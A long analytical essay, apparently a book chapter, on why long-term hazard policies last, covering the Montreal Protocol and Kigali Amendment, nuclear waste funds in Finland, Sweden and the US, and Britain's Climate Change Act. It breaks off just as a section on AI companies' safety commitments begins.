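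Popular accounts usually leave out most of this history. *Lessons from Ozone* says industry resistance collapsed within two years of the discovery of the ozone hole. A newspaper editorial quoted in Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* credits DuPont with rolling out affordable replacements in the 1980s. Neither the hole nor DuPont alone would have been enough to bring about an agreement. The hole alarmed people when negotiations and an EPA decision were already due, and DuPont was facing new rules on a product that the 1978 aerosol ban had made much less profitable.

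The treaty was too weak to close the hole. The EPA had estimated that just stopping the buildup of chlorine would require an 85% cut in CFC production, and by 1988 scientists had concluded that even a stable level of chlorine would make the hole permanent.

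## How the ozone treaty was strengthened and enforced

Governments have tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly since 1987, amending it five times and bringing its timetables forward six times. The most important changes were these:

| Meeting | CFC targets for developed countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut 20% by mid-1993 and 50% by mid-1998 | Freeze halons from 1992 |
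| London, 1990 | Phase out by 2000 | Add two chlorinated solvents; create a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase out by 1996 | Phase out halons by 1994; add HCFCs and methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 2007 | – | Bring the HCFC phase-out forward by ten years |
| Kigali, 2016 | – | Add HFCs and cut them by 80–85% |

Companies adopted gases called HCFCs as a stopgap because they do much less damage to ozone than CFCs. HFCs don't destroy ozone at all, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. Developing countries had later deadlines, including 2010 for CFCs.

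### Reviews and expert panels

Members must review the limits at least every four years, and expert panels report to them before each review, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). The panels cover atmospheric science, the effects of ultraviolet light, and technology and economics. The experts don't represent governments or companies, and they set out options without recommending a policy.

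In the early 1980s, American regulators lacked engineering advice independent of CFC makers. The technology panel later provided it. In 1989 the panel concluded that the world could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

Many of the panel's experts worked for companies that used CFCs and needed replacements because governments had agreed to a 50% cut. Nortel, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. By early 1992 it had stopped, mostly by switching to a soldering method that made cleaning unnecessary. Parson gives these panels much of the credit for the later phase-outs, because each report could draw on what companies had learned while meeting the previous target.

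### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits or deadlines for a chemical that the treaty already covers. It normally binds every member six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Governments need an amendment to add a chemical or create a new institution, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments adjusted the HCFC timetable in September 2007, and the new deadlines bound every member by May 2008. By contrast, 23 of the 198 members had still not ratified the Kigali Amendment ten years after its adoption in October 2016, based on figures in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

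If members can't agree on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can impose it, provided that majority includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones. Members have never used this power. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat told them that a contest for a committee seat might lead to the first vote in the treaty's history.

Governments probably tolerate adjustments because they have already accepted limits on the chemical and are arguing only about the pace. Some have also prepared their laws for adjustments. Since 1990, the US Clean Air Act has required the EPA to speed up the American phase-out if the treaty's timetable accelerates. Congress has never managed to agree on a similar rule for the Stockholm Convention.

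### Trade limits

The treaty bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and later stopped importing products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's targets.

To see how such limits change a country's choice, suppose it gains $50 million from trade in CFCs and goods that contain them. If it joins the treaty, it must spend $30 million on substitutes, but its own cuts save it $10 million in health costs. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether it joins or not. Without trade limits, joining leaves it $20 million worse off, so it stays out.

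With trade limits, the country can trade only with those that make the same choice. If a share *p* of its trade is with members, it loses 50*p* million dollars of trade by staying out and 50(1 − *p*) million by joining:

| Share of its trade that is with members (*p*) | Payoff from joining ($ million) | Payoff from staying out ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −70 | 0 |
| 50% | −45 | −25 |
| 70% | −35 | −35 |
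| 90% | −25 | −45 |
| 100% | −20 | −50 |

When treaty members limit trade with non-members, a country outside the treaty does better by joining once members account for more than 70% of its trade. Below that share, the limits discourage it from joining, so they can help bring in the remaining countries but can't get a treaty started. The negotiators therefore delayed the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. As a result, the largest markets had already joined when the limits took effect.

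Threats to stop trading are often empty because they also hurt the countries that make them. The treaty's threat was easier to believe because members didn't want foreign factories to take over the CFC business that their own companies were giving up. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992, probably partly because of the threat. The Stimson Center considers the trade limits a significant incentive, but their effect is hard to measure because most developing countries joined after the London meeting, when the treaty also offered them money.

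### Paying developing countries

China and India did not join the treaty in 1987. Few people in either country owned a refrigerator yet, and both countries objected to paying more for refrigerators because of damage that rich countries had caused. In London, developed countries promised to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning the extra cost of switching to substitutes, through a new Multilateral Fund. They pledged $160 million for the first three years and $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

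In the example above, if the fund pays the full $30 million, the country should join once members account for 40% of its trade instead of 70%, so money and trade limits reinforce each other.

Donors could have broken their promise of funding once developing countries had joined the treaty, which is the weakness of compensation that Fernandez and Rodrik describe. The London terms gave some protection against this. A developing country that can't meet its targets because the money hasn't arrived can notify the secretariat, and other members can't start the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to consider the problem. Developed and developing countries also have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group.

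Donors had contributed about $5 billion by November 2023, and the budget for 2024–2026 was nearly $1 billion. In November 2026 members agreed on only $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and $335 million of that is left over from earlier years. The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need $1.230–1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported, so the package covers 41–57% of the need.

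The secretariat calls the package adequate. The leftover money does suggest that countries have been slower to spend than the panel assumed, so the shortfall may matter less than it appears. But the panel expects countries to need at least another $1.1 billion in 2030–2032, and a fund that postpones projects now will have more to pay for then.

### Exemptions

The treaty's members can allow production of a banned chemical for an "essential use", one that is necessary for health or safety or critical to society and has no practical alternative. Asthma inhalers were the main essential use of CFCs. Governments had to justify the exemptions repeatedly, and the last ones for CFC inhalers ended in the mid-2010s.

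Exemptions for methyl bromide were more generous. In 2005, the official phase-out date for developed countries, American farmers and other users received an exemption equal to more than a third of the country's earlier consumption. But they had to keep reapplying, and by 2017 the exemption had fallen to zero.

Members have done much less about exemptions with no expiry date. Exporters and port authorities still use roughly 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year to kill pests in traded goods. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that feedstock use of ozone-depleting substances rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The technology panel had assumed that only 0.5% would leak from well-designed and well-managed plants. Governments accepted this figure for all plants, and for decades nobody had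 to reapply for the exemption and defend the figure.

### When a country misses a target

A committee of ten member countries handles non-compliance, usually after a country reports its own failure. The committee and the country agree on a plan with yearly targets, which the full membership then adopts. A country that keeps to its plan can get help from the fund, while one that doesn't can receive a formal caution and eventually lose its treaty rights, including the right to trade with other members.

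Russia and several of its neighbours announced in 1995 that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Other members tied aid to progress and restricted Russia's CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories. Russia stopped production at the end of 2000, five years late. Expelling Russia would have been quicker but would have left its factories running.

Cases are now mostly routine, and members adopted nine of the committee's decisions in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The procedure works well when a government admits it has a problem, but it is much weaker when the government is unaware of the problem or doesn't report it.

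### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

All countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for use in products such as insulating foam by 2010, and none reported still making it. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed that someone probably was still making it.

Scientists detected unexpected CFC-11 emissions by measuring the gas in the atmosphere. The atmosphere destroys roughly 2% of its CFC-11 each year, so if the total falls by less than that, new emissions must be making up the difference. Scientists expected some emissions from old foam and refrigerators, but these should have been shrinking. Instead, the decline in CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012, and they calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. At a station in Hawaii, the gas was arriving together with other pollution from eastern Asia.

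That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues confirmed the source with measurements from South Korea and a small Japanese island. The concentration at a station jumps when the wind blows from a place that is emitting the gas, so the researchers used weather models to trace the air backwards and looked for the pattern of emissions that best explained the jumps. They found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

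China inspected foam companies and closed illegal factories. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase.

The damage was probably small because the production stopped fairly soon. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* reports simulations in which the CFC-11 released up to then had little effect. If most of the gas was going into foam, the factories had made about six times as much as had escaped, and the rest would leak out over decades. Even if they had then taken ten years to stop, recovery would have been delayed by about two years.

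National reports could not have exposed this production, because the factories were hiding it from their own government. The compliance committee relies on those reports, so it had nothing to investigate until the scientists published. The scientists took about five years to notice, and they were lucky to have two stations downwind of eastern China. Rigby's team could account for only about half of the global increase, and nobody has traced the rest. Much of the world has no station close enough to identify a single region's emissions.

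Governments have been slow to fix this. In November 2026 they discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. The existing network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), which cites a warning from WMO. There is another unexplained gap, between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants. Members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging one another to share data voluntarily.

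### The Kigali Amendment

The treaty's success had helped create demand for HFCs, which companies adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs. By 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year. Climate negotiations already covered HFC emissions, but the ozone treaty had the fund, the panels and a working system for phasing out chemicals, so governments extended it to HFCs even though they don't destroy ozone.

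The schedule for cutting HFCs has three tracks. Developed countries began in 2019 and must cut 85% by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, froze their use in 2024 and must cut 80% by 2045. India and some other hot countries start in 2028 and must cut 85% by 2047. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

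The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2022, with more than 20 Republican senators voting in favor. American manufacturers supported it because they had already developed replacements and would have faced trade limits from 2033 if the United States had not joined. DuPont had been in a similar position over CFCs in the late 1980s.

### Recovery and the remaining gaps

The ozone layer is recovering, but scientists have pushed back the expected date. In 2006 they forecast that chlorine over the middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level in 2049, but by 2022 they had revised the date to 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. The date changed partly because scientists had better estimates of how long the gases last, and partly because emissions were larger than expected. The full version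 of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Feedstock emissions are the largest gap that governments could close quickly. If plants keep leaking at current rates, the recovery date for chlorine will slip again, from 2066 to 2073, according to Reimann and colleagues. Carbon tetrachloride would do the most harm. Chemical companies use it to make the newest refrigerants, which are replacing HFCs, so the Kigali Amendment is increasing demand for an ozone-depleting feedstock. Members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but reached no agreement.

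The treaty does not cover some threats to the ozone layer. Emissions of dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, could delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by about five years if they stay at their 2019 level, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. Rockets release chlorine and soot, and *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that 2,040 launches a year would reduce Antarctic ozone in spring by 3.9%.

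### Was the problem just easy?

Sceptics say the treaty worked because CFCs were easy to give up. Only 15 companies made them, by one count, the substitutes turned out to be affordable, and the largest producers could profit from the change. In *Montreal Protocol*, Banerjee (2025) hopes for a similar treaty on fossil fuels but concedes that phasing them out is harder.

The sceptics are largely right, because the same institutions have done less well with chemicals that are harder to control. Methyl bromide had many users with different crops and pests, and American exemptions lasted more than a decade past the deadline. Nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone, comes mostly from fertiliser and manure on millions of farms, and the treaty doesn't limit it. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed only asking the expert panels for more information about it, then withdrew the proposal immediately after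 presenting it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs isn't much of a counterexample, because HFCs involve many of the same companies and products as CFCs.

But phasing out CFCs didn't look easy in 1987. Experts had doubted that even a 50% cut was possible, and much of what made the phase-out affordable came after governments set a deadline. An easy problem can also stay unsolved if countries expect others to undercut them, as European and American producers did for years. The treaty's institutions seem good at making a moderately hard problem easier, but there is little sign that they could do the same where no substitute is expected.

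On the four outcomes, the treaty scores better than any of the nuclear waste programmes:

| Outcome | Ozone-depleting substances | HFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision taken | Yes, in 1987, and made much stricter in 1990 and 1992 | Yes, in 2016 |
| Kept in force | Yes, for nearly 40 years | Yes, so far |
| Carried out | Almost entirely, apart from some illegal production; exempt feedstocks still leak | On schedule, but most of the cuts are still to come |
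| Hazard reduced | Yes; chlorine is falling and ozone is slowly recovering | Too early to judge |

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, about when the Antarctic ozone layer is now expected to recover.

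## What keeps a decision in force after governments and markets change

Scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2066, ten four-year terms of government from now. A policy with a 90% chance of surviving each term has a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9^10). At 95% a term the chance is 60%, and at 99% it is 90%.

| Chance of surviving each term | 3 terms (12 years) | 10 terms (40 years) | 25 terms (100 years) |
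|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 7% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 28% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 78% |

A policy with a 90% chance of surviving each term is more likely to last three terms (about 73%) than a policy with a 95% chance is to last ten (about 60%). So a government can protect a policy by finishing it sooner, or by doing something early that is hard to undo, such as closing a factory.

The table assumes that terms are independent and that the chance never changes, but neither is quite true. One party may win several elections in a row, or a long recession may threaten a policy in one term after another. A policy can also become more secure as people get used to it, or less secure once the cheap measures give way to expensive ones.

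Policies also differ in how likely they are to survive. If every policy had a 90% chance of surviving each term, 35% would last ten terms. If half had a 99% chance and half had an 81% chance, the average for the first term would still be 90%, but 51% would last ten terms, because the weaker policies would fail early and leave mostly stronger ones. An old policy may therefore seem to have grown stronger with age when it was strong from the start.

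### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A new government may drop a policy because it has different aims. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described a problem that would remain even if every government had the same aims and could foresee the effects of its actions. The best policy to promise today may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the promise. Economists call this time inconsistency.

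Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. The government could announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best remaining choice. People foresee this and build, and the army's engineers then have to put up dams and levees. Kydland and Prescott argue that this happens even when each official considers the whole future, because nothing makes later officials consider how people's expectations of them affect behaviour now.

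Nuclear waste poses the same problem. A government can require reactor owners to pay for disposal, but if an owner goes bankrupt and leaves a pool full of spent fuel, the state will step in because leaving the fuel unattended would be worse. An owner who expects this has less reason to save. Collecting the money while the reactor is still running avoids this problem.

Doubt about whether a policy will last can help to end it. Suppose a substitute for a banned chemical needs a $100 million factory, which will earn $150 million if the ban lasts and nothing if it doesn't. A company should build the factory only if it thinks the ban has more than a two-thirds chance of lasting. If companies are less confident, no substitute appears, the ban becomes more burdensome, and the next government has a better reason to lift it.

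A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a decision harder to abandon later. Examples include laws, contracts, dedicated funds and independent central banks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) credits the economists' Nobel-winning work with shifting attention from individual decisions to the design of institutions, and with leading to the central bank reforms of the 1990s.

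### Three waste funds

Finland, Sweden and the United States all made electricity producers pay in advance for disposing of their waste. The three funds work quite differently.

In Finland, each reactor owner estimates every year the cost of dealing with all the waste it has produced so far. The ministry reviews and confirms the figure, and the owner must then have that amount in the fund. The calculation uses current prices and available technology, with no discounting, according to a ministry official's presentation, *Nuclear Waste Management Fund* (Väätäinen, 2018). For a €100 million job due in 50 years, an owner must therefore provide the full €100 million now. A fund that counted on a real return of 2% a year would need only €37 million. If the return turned out to be 1%, that fund would have €61 million when the bill arrived, and someone else would have to cover the remaining €39 million.

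The Finnish rule costs the owners less than it might seem to, because in 2018 each company could borrow back 75% of its share of the fund at slightly above the market interest rate. But much of the money may then be in the hands of the companies whose failure the fund is meant to cover, so the fund's protection depends heavily on the collateral they provide for the loans.

The fund is outside the state budget, so a finance minister can't simply spend it on something else in a bad year. It keeps money ready in case the state becomes liable for the waste, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2024). At the end of 2023 it held about €2.8 billion, enough to cover the estimated cost of the remaining work, including dismantling the reactors. By the end of 2025 it held €3.0 billion, according to a ministry release cited in OKDiario's *Finland has opened what’s being billed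 as the first permanent facility* (2026).

Sweden relies more on money that its owners have yet to pay. They contribute a fee on each kilowatt-hour, which the government sets on the advice of the National Debt Office, known in Swedish as Riksgälden. The office also decides what the fund may pay for. In 2024 it released 4.1 billion kronor, mostly to the companies doing the work, but also 4.6 million to Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the two municipalities that had competed for the repository, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed?*

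At the end of 2024 the Swedish fund held about 83 billion kronor. The remaining work will cost an estimated 151 billion, according to *Funding*, a page by the industry's waste company, SKB. Future fees and returns are supposed to cover the difference, and owners guarantee 81 billion in case they don't.

Bad markets test this design. The fund's real return averaged −1.93% over the five years to 2024, according to Sweden's Nuclear Waste Fund, the authority that manages it. The government can respond by raising fees, but only while the reactors are earning money. Riksgälden has warned that if returns disappoint after a reactor closes, a company with no income must cover the shortfall. Parent companies provide the guarantees for reactor owners, so the guarantees may be worth least in a slump in the electricity business, when the state is most likely to need them.

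A government can also weaken a fund by changing an assumption. In December 2025, Sweden began calculating fees assuming reactors would run for 60 years instead of 50, which spreads the cost over more electricity. The fee for the Forsmark plant fell from 5.6 öre per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to 3.1 öre in 2026. The state got larger required guarantees in return. But Riksgälden's *Kärnavfallsavgifter och säkerhetsbelopp* (2026) reports that the industry has systematically underestimated its costs and its latest estimate is much higher than the previous one. Riksgälden still proposes to keep most fees for 2027–2029 at about their present level, partly because it must now assume higher returns on the fund's investments.

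The principle that owners pay may be weakening too. The Swedish government wants permission to share the fixed costs of a separate waste system with Videberg Kraft, a company planning new reactors, according to its *New nuclear power is an investment in society* (2026). Those costs are around 122 billion kronor. If the state takes a large share, taxpayers will pay for something that Swedish law has so far assigned to the industry.

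The American fund is the largest of the three but pays for the least work. It held $51.4 billion in September 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. That year it gained $1.9 billion in interest and other income, while the whole waste programme spent $22 million. For 2026 the department asked for $12 million from the fund, which, according to its *Nuclear Waste Fund Oversight*, would pay for managing the investments and contracts and for looking after the Yucca Mountain site, including its security.

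| | Finland | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has paid | Reactor owners | Reactor owners | Electricity customers, through utilities, until 2014 |
| Who releases the money | The ministry in charge of the fund | The National Debt Office | Congress, by annual vote |
| Protection in a downturn | Full funding without discounting; collateral for loans | Higher fees; guarantees from parent companies | Investments in Treasury securities |
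| Main weakness | Lending to the companies that owe the money | Optimistic assumptions about costs, returns and reactor lifetimes | Congress doesn't release the money |

The American fund holds government bonds, which means the Treasury has borrowed the money and will have to raise cash to repay it. The Finnish and Swedish funds also hold government bonds, and Sweden still pays its waste company every year. That is a reason to doubt the claim, sometimes made, that the American fund doesn't exist because Congress has already spent it.

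The important difference between the funds is who can authorise spending. Money spent from the American fund counts as ordinary federal spending, so it competes with other programmes under the same budget limits, even though electricity customers paid it specifically for nuclear waste disposal. Congress also has little to spend it on, because the law still allows only one repository site and Congress won't fund work there. Although the fund has kept the money from being spent on other things, it has not helped get a repository built.

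### A law with an independent adviser

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is a good test of what a law can do, because it addresses a long-term hazard and has outlasted several governments. The House of Commons passed it by 463 votes to 3. It set a target for 2050 and requires governments to set a "carbon budget", a limit on total emissions, for each five-year period. Each budget must be set about 12 years ahead, so one government often sets a budget that another has to meet.

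The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, a group of independent experts that recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject a recommended level, but they have to publish their reasons. The committee is much weaker than a central bank, which can set interest rates itself.

An early test came in 2011, when the Treasury and the business department resisted the proposed carbon budget for 2023–2027. The coalition government adopted the budget but promised to review it in 2014. Under the Act, ministers can change a budget only after taking the committee's advice, and only if circumstances have changed significantly. The committee found that they hadn't, and the government left the budget unchanged. In 2019 Parliament tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero without a formal vote.

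Courts have enforced the UK's Climate Change Act, but their power is limited. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, partly because ministers had too little information about whether the policies would work. It ordered the government to write better plans. But ministers aren't fined if emissions exceed a budget, and the court can't carry out the policies itself.

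Britain met its first three carbon budgets, and by 2024 its emissions were about half their 1990 level. The Act was only one cause. Power companies had begun switching from coal to gas in the 1990s, and the 2008 recession made the early budgets easy to meet. The Act probably influenced electricity most, because investors there needed to believe that policy would last.

Britain's Climate Change Act is now in more danger than at any time since it passed in 2008. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it, arguing that its targets raised energy costs and limited what ministers could do. Reform UK, which led most national polls that year, also wanted to abandon net zero. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced the net zero target, called repeal a "catastrophic mistake", and the CBI, a large business lobby, said companies had relied on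 the Act when they invested.

An ordinary majority in Parliament could repeal the Act, because no British parliament can bind the next one. The Act has still been valuable because it made quiet backsliding harder. By 2025 it had survived six changes of prime minister, but both main parties supported it for most of that time. Whether it can survive a government that openly campaigned against it is still unknown.

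### Reforms that create their own defenders

The American political scientist Eric Patashnik found in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that passing a reform often leaves its opponents organised and ready to challenge it again. Reforms were more likely to last when they broke up the old arrangements and led companies to invest on the assumption that the new rules would stay.

Congress ended federal control of American airline fares and routes in 1978 and closed the agency responsible at the end of 1984. Airlines rebuilt their networks around large hubs, new carriers appeared, and several established ones went bankrupt. A politician who wanted to restore the old system would then have had no agency to run it and support from few airlines.

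The Tax Reform Act of 1986 didn't last as well. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by closing loopholes, but the committees that wrote tax breaks kept their powers, and no organised group had much to lose when a loophole came back. By 2005 Congress had made almost 15,000 changes to the tax code. A 1996 law to phase out many farm subsidies did even worse. Farm groups remained as strong as ever, and when crop prices fell they got emergency payments and then, in 2002, a new subsidy law.

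Whether a decision lasts also depends on when people pay and when they benefit. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged the better-off among them up to $800 each for the first year. The new drug coverage was not due to start until 1991. Many of those paying already had similar private insurance, and they were furious. Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. Long-term hazards are an extreme case, since many of the people who pay to reduce them will never benefit.

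Patashnik's argument fits the ozone treaty well. Companies that had built factories for substitutes didn't want cheap CFCs back on the market, and American manufacturers later lobbied for the Kigali Amendment. The argument also fits Eurajoki, where the town would now lose jobs and tax revenue if the repository were abandoned. But a policy can also lead companies to defend a half-measure. Those that had invested in HCFCs, the stopgap replacements for CFCs, wanted to keep selling them for many years to recover their money.

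In 1990 Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and power companies spent heavily on scrubbers and cleaner coal. Patashnik counted the market among his successes, but after his book appeared, court rulings and new regulations made the permits almost worthless. Emissions still kept falling, helped by cheap natural gas, stricter rules and the scrubbers that companies had already installed.

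Patashnik looked at a few American reforms, so his conclusions are better as a guide to what to look for than as a general law. It is also hard to tell whether investment by companies makes a policy last, because companies invest most in policies they already expect to last.

### Sharing power

Andersson and Lindvall (2018), in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, suggest why coalitions might take better care of the future. In their model, a party in power can make a sacrifice now so that government works better later. Both parties want better government, but each has only an even chance of being in office when the benefit arrives, and each values good government less when its rival uses it for purposes that party dislikes.

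Suppose an investment costs 10 and will yield 15, and the two parties want opposite things. Under single-party rule, the governing party gains 15 if it stays in power and nothing if it loses. With even odds of staying in power, its expected benefit is 7.5, so it doesn't invest. It would invest only if the return were at least twice the cost. If the parties always govern together, neither can change policy alone, so both expect the present compromise to continue. They will then make any investment that returns more than it costs.

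The same arrangement works badly in a crisis. If an emergency calls for a temporary measure that only one party likes, the other may block it for fear of never getting rid of it. Andersson and Lindvall therefore don't recommend one constitution for every country. This trade-off is awkward for long-term hazards, because policies are often adopted because of a crisis but need a stable compromise to last.

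The evidence from real governments is suggestive. Finnegan's results on electoral rules and climate policy fit the model. In *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments*, Jacques analysed party manifestos in 28 rich countries and found that parties with a better chance of entering office generally devoted a larger share of their manifestos to technology and infrastructure, presumably because they expected to be in office to see the results. In the fifth of cases where other institutions constrained the government most, a party's chance of entering office made no detectable difference to that share.

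That fits the idea that sharing power reassures parties who fear losing it. But manifestos record promises, not spending, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. What parties wrote about the environment, the topic closest to technological hazards, depended mostly on whether they were left-wing.

Coalitions may also simply be bad at changing anything. Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010), in *Public Spending, Public Deficits and Government Coalitions*, studied 33 parliamentary democracies from 1972 to 2000 and found that coalitions tended to leave public spending where it was. A country that rarely changes course will keep bad policies as well as good ones.

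### Binding people who haven't voted yet

Critics of commitment devices question whether today's voters have the right to restrict tomorrow's, since a majority that can't change a policy it dislikes is not really governing itself. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not own it. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years and concluded that every law should expire after that time.

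There is also the practical objection that people who write a policy for the next 40 years will get some of it wrong, and a device that protects the policy will protect the mistakes too. The 1987 amendment naming Yucca Mountain has lasted nearly 40 years and is the main legal obstacle to looking for another repository site.

The objection that it is undemocratic to bind later voters is weaker for hazards that accumulate, because doing nothing binds them too. Later voters can repeal a law more easily than they can get rid of the plutonium or PFAS left to them. Jefferson's principle that one generation has no right to bind another supports both sides, since he also thought that no generation had the right to leave its debts to the next.

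Scheduled review is a better answer to the objection about mistakes, because it lets people revise a policy without abandoning it. Members of the ozone treaty have used their regular reviews mainly to tighten its limits. A review clause also keeps the policy in force when nobody can agree, so opponents have to win an argument for changing it. A sunset clause would end the policy in that case, so its supporters would have to win every time.

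A government can still use a review to dismantle a decision. Ministers might appoint reviewers who share their view, or relax one technical assumption after another until little of the decision remains. It helps if an independent body does the review and the law says in advance what evidence would justify a change. The British review of 2014 met both conditions. Reviewers must also be free to recommend weaker rules, or critics would be right to call the review a formality.

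### Comparing the cases

The table below compares the hazard cases on six conditions that might explain why some decisions lasted and led to results. "Protected money" means money that is both reserved for the purpose and available to spend. A dash means the condition doesn't apply, because nothing can substitute for disposing of waste that already exists.

| Case | Clear responsibility | Protected money | Independent assessment | Acceptable terms for those who pay | Substitute | Delay costs the decision-maker | Result so far |
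|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, for developing countries | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly after the rules | Yes, for US producers by 1986 | Almost completely phased out |
| HFCs | Yes | Yes, for developing countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through trade limits | On schedule |
| PCBs | For production, but not for old equipment | No | Yes, from 1966 | Mostly | Yes | Hardly | Production ended; disposal late |
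| PFAS | Disputed | No | Late | Disputed | For some uses | Only once lawsuits grew | A few restricted |
| Finland, spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Repository licensed in October 2026, but not yet operating |
| Sweden, spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Repository under construction |
| Canada, spent fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far | – | Weakly | Site chosen |
| France, high-level waste | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; no local veto | – | Weakly | Awaiting permission to build |
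| UK, high-level waste | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | In one area | – | No | No site |
| US, weapons waste in New Mexico | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Open |
| US, Yucca Mountain | In law | No | Yes | No | – | No | Stalled |

For nuclear waste, "those who pay" includes the host community, which bears the burden even when it receives money.

Terms that the affected parties accept and a penalty for governments that delay best distinguish the decisions that lasted from those that failed. The decisions on CFCs, HFCs, the Finnish and Swedish repositories and the New Mexico plant had both. Yucca Mountain had neither. Nevada rejected the terms, and delay put little pressure on Congress because damages for breach of contract came from an account it doesn't have to vote on. PCB production is an exception, because governments ended it without facing much of a penalty for delay. The ban was cheap because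 good substitutes existed and owners could keep most of their equipment. Destroying the old equipment is expensive, and that work is badly behind schedule.

Independent assessment appears in both successes and failures. Regulators' staff approved the safety case for Yucca Mountain, but their approval made almost no difference. Assessment is still useful, because PFAS stayed in use for decades while outsiders lacked the facts. It seems to help establish that a problem exists, but does much less to make anyone pay to solve it.

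Responsibility is also clear in both groups, at least on paper. American law makes the Department of Energy responsible for disposal, but the department can't do it without money from Congress. Finnish law gives the job to companies that have the money and could have lost their operating licences.

Protected funding helped in Finland and Sweden, but the New Mexico plant opened on annual appropriations instead. A large fund that nobody can spend didn't help Yucca Mountain. Substitutes made the chemical bans much easier, but they aren't enough on their own, since many uses of PFAS continue despite good alternatives.

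"Acceptable terms" is partly circular, because the best sign that people find terms acceptable is that they accept them. The harm from delay is more useful for prediction, because one can check it before knowing the result. Canada will be a good test. It has money, responsible companies and two hosts that have agreed to proceed, but nobody will suffer much if the repository opens in the 2060s instead of the 2040s. If Canada keeps to its timetable, the harm from delay matters less than these cases suggest.

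## What has happened to AI safety commitments under competition and elections

Most AI safety promises come from the companies that build the technology, so a company can usually change its own without outside approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its best-known promise publicly and explained why. That makes it easier to criticise than competitors that never promised as much.

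### The promise to pause

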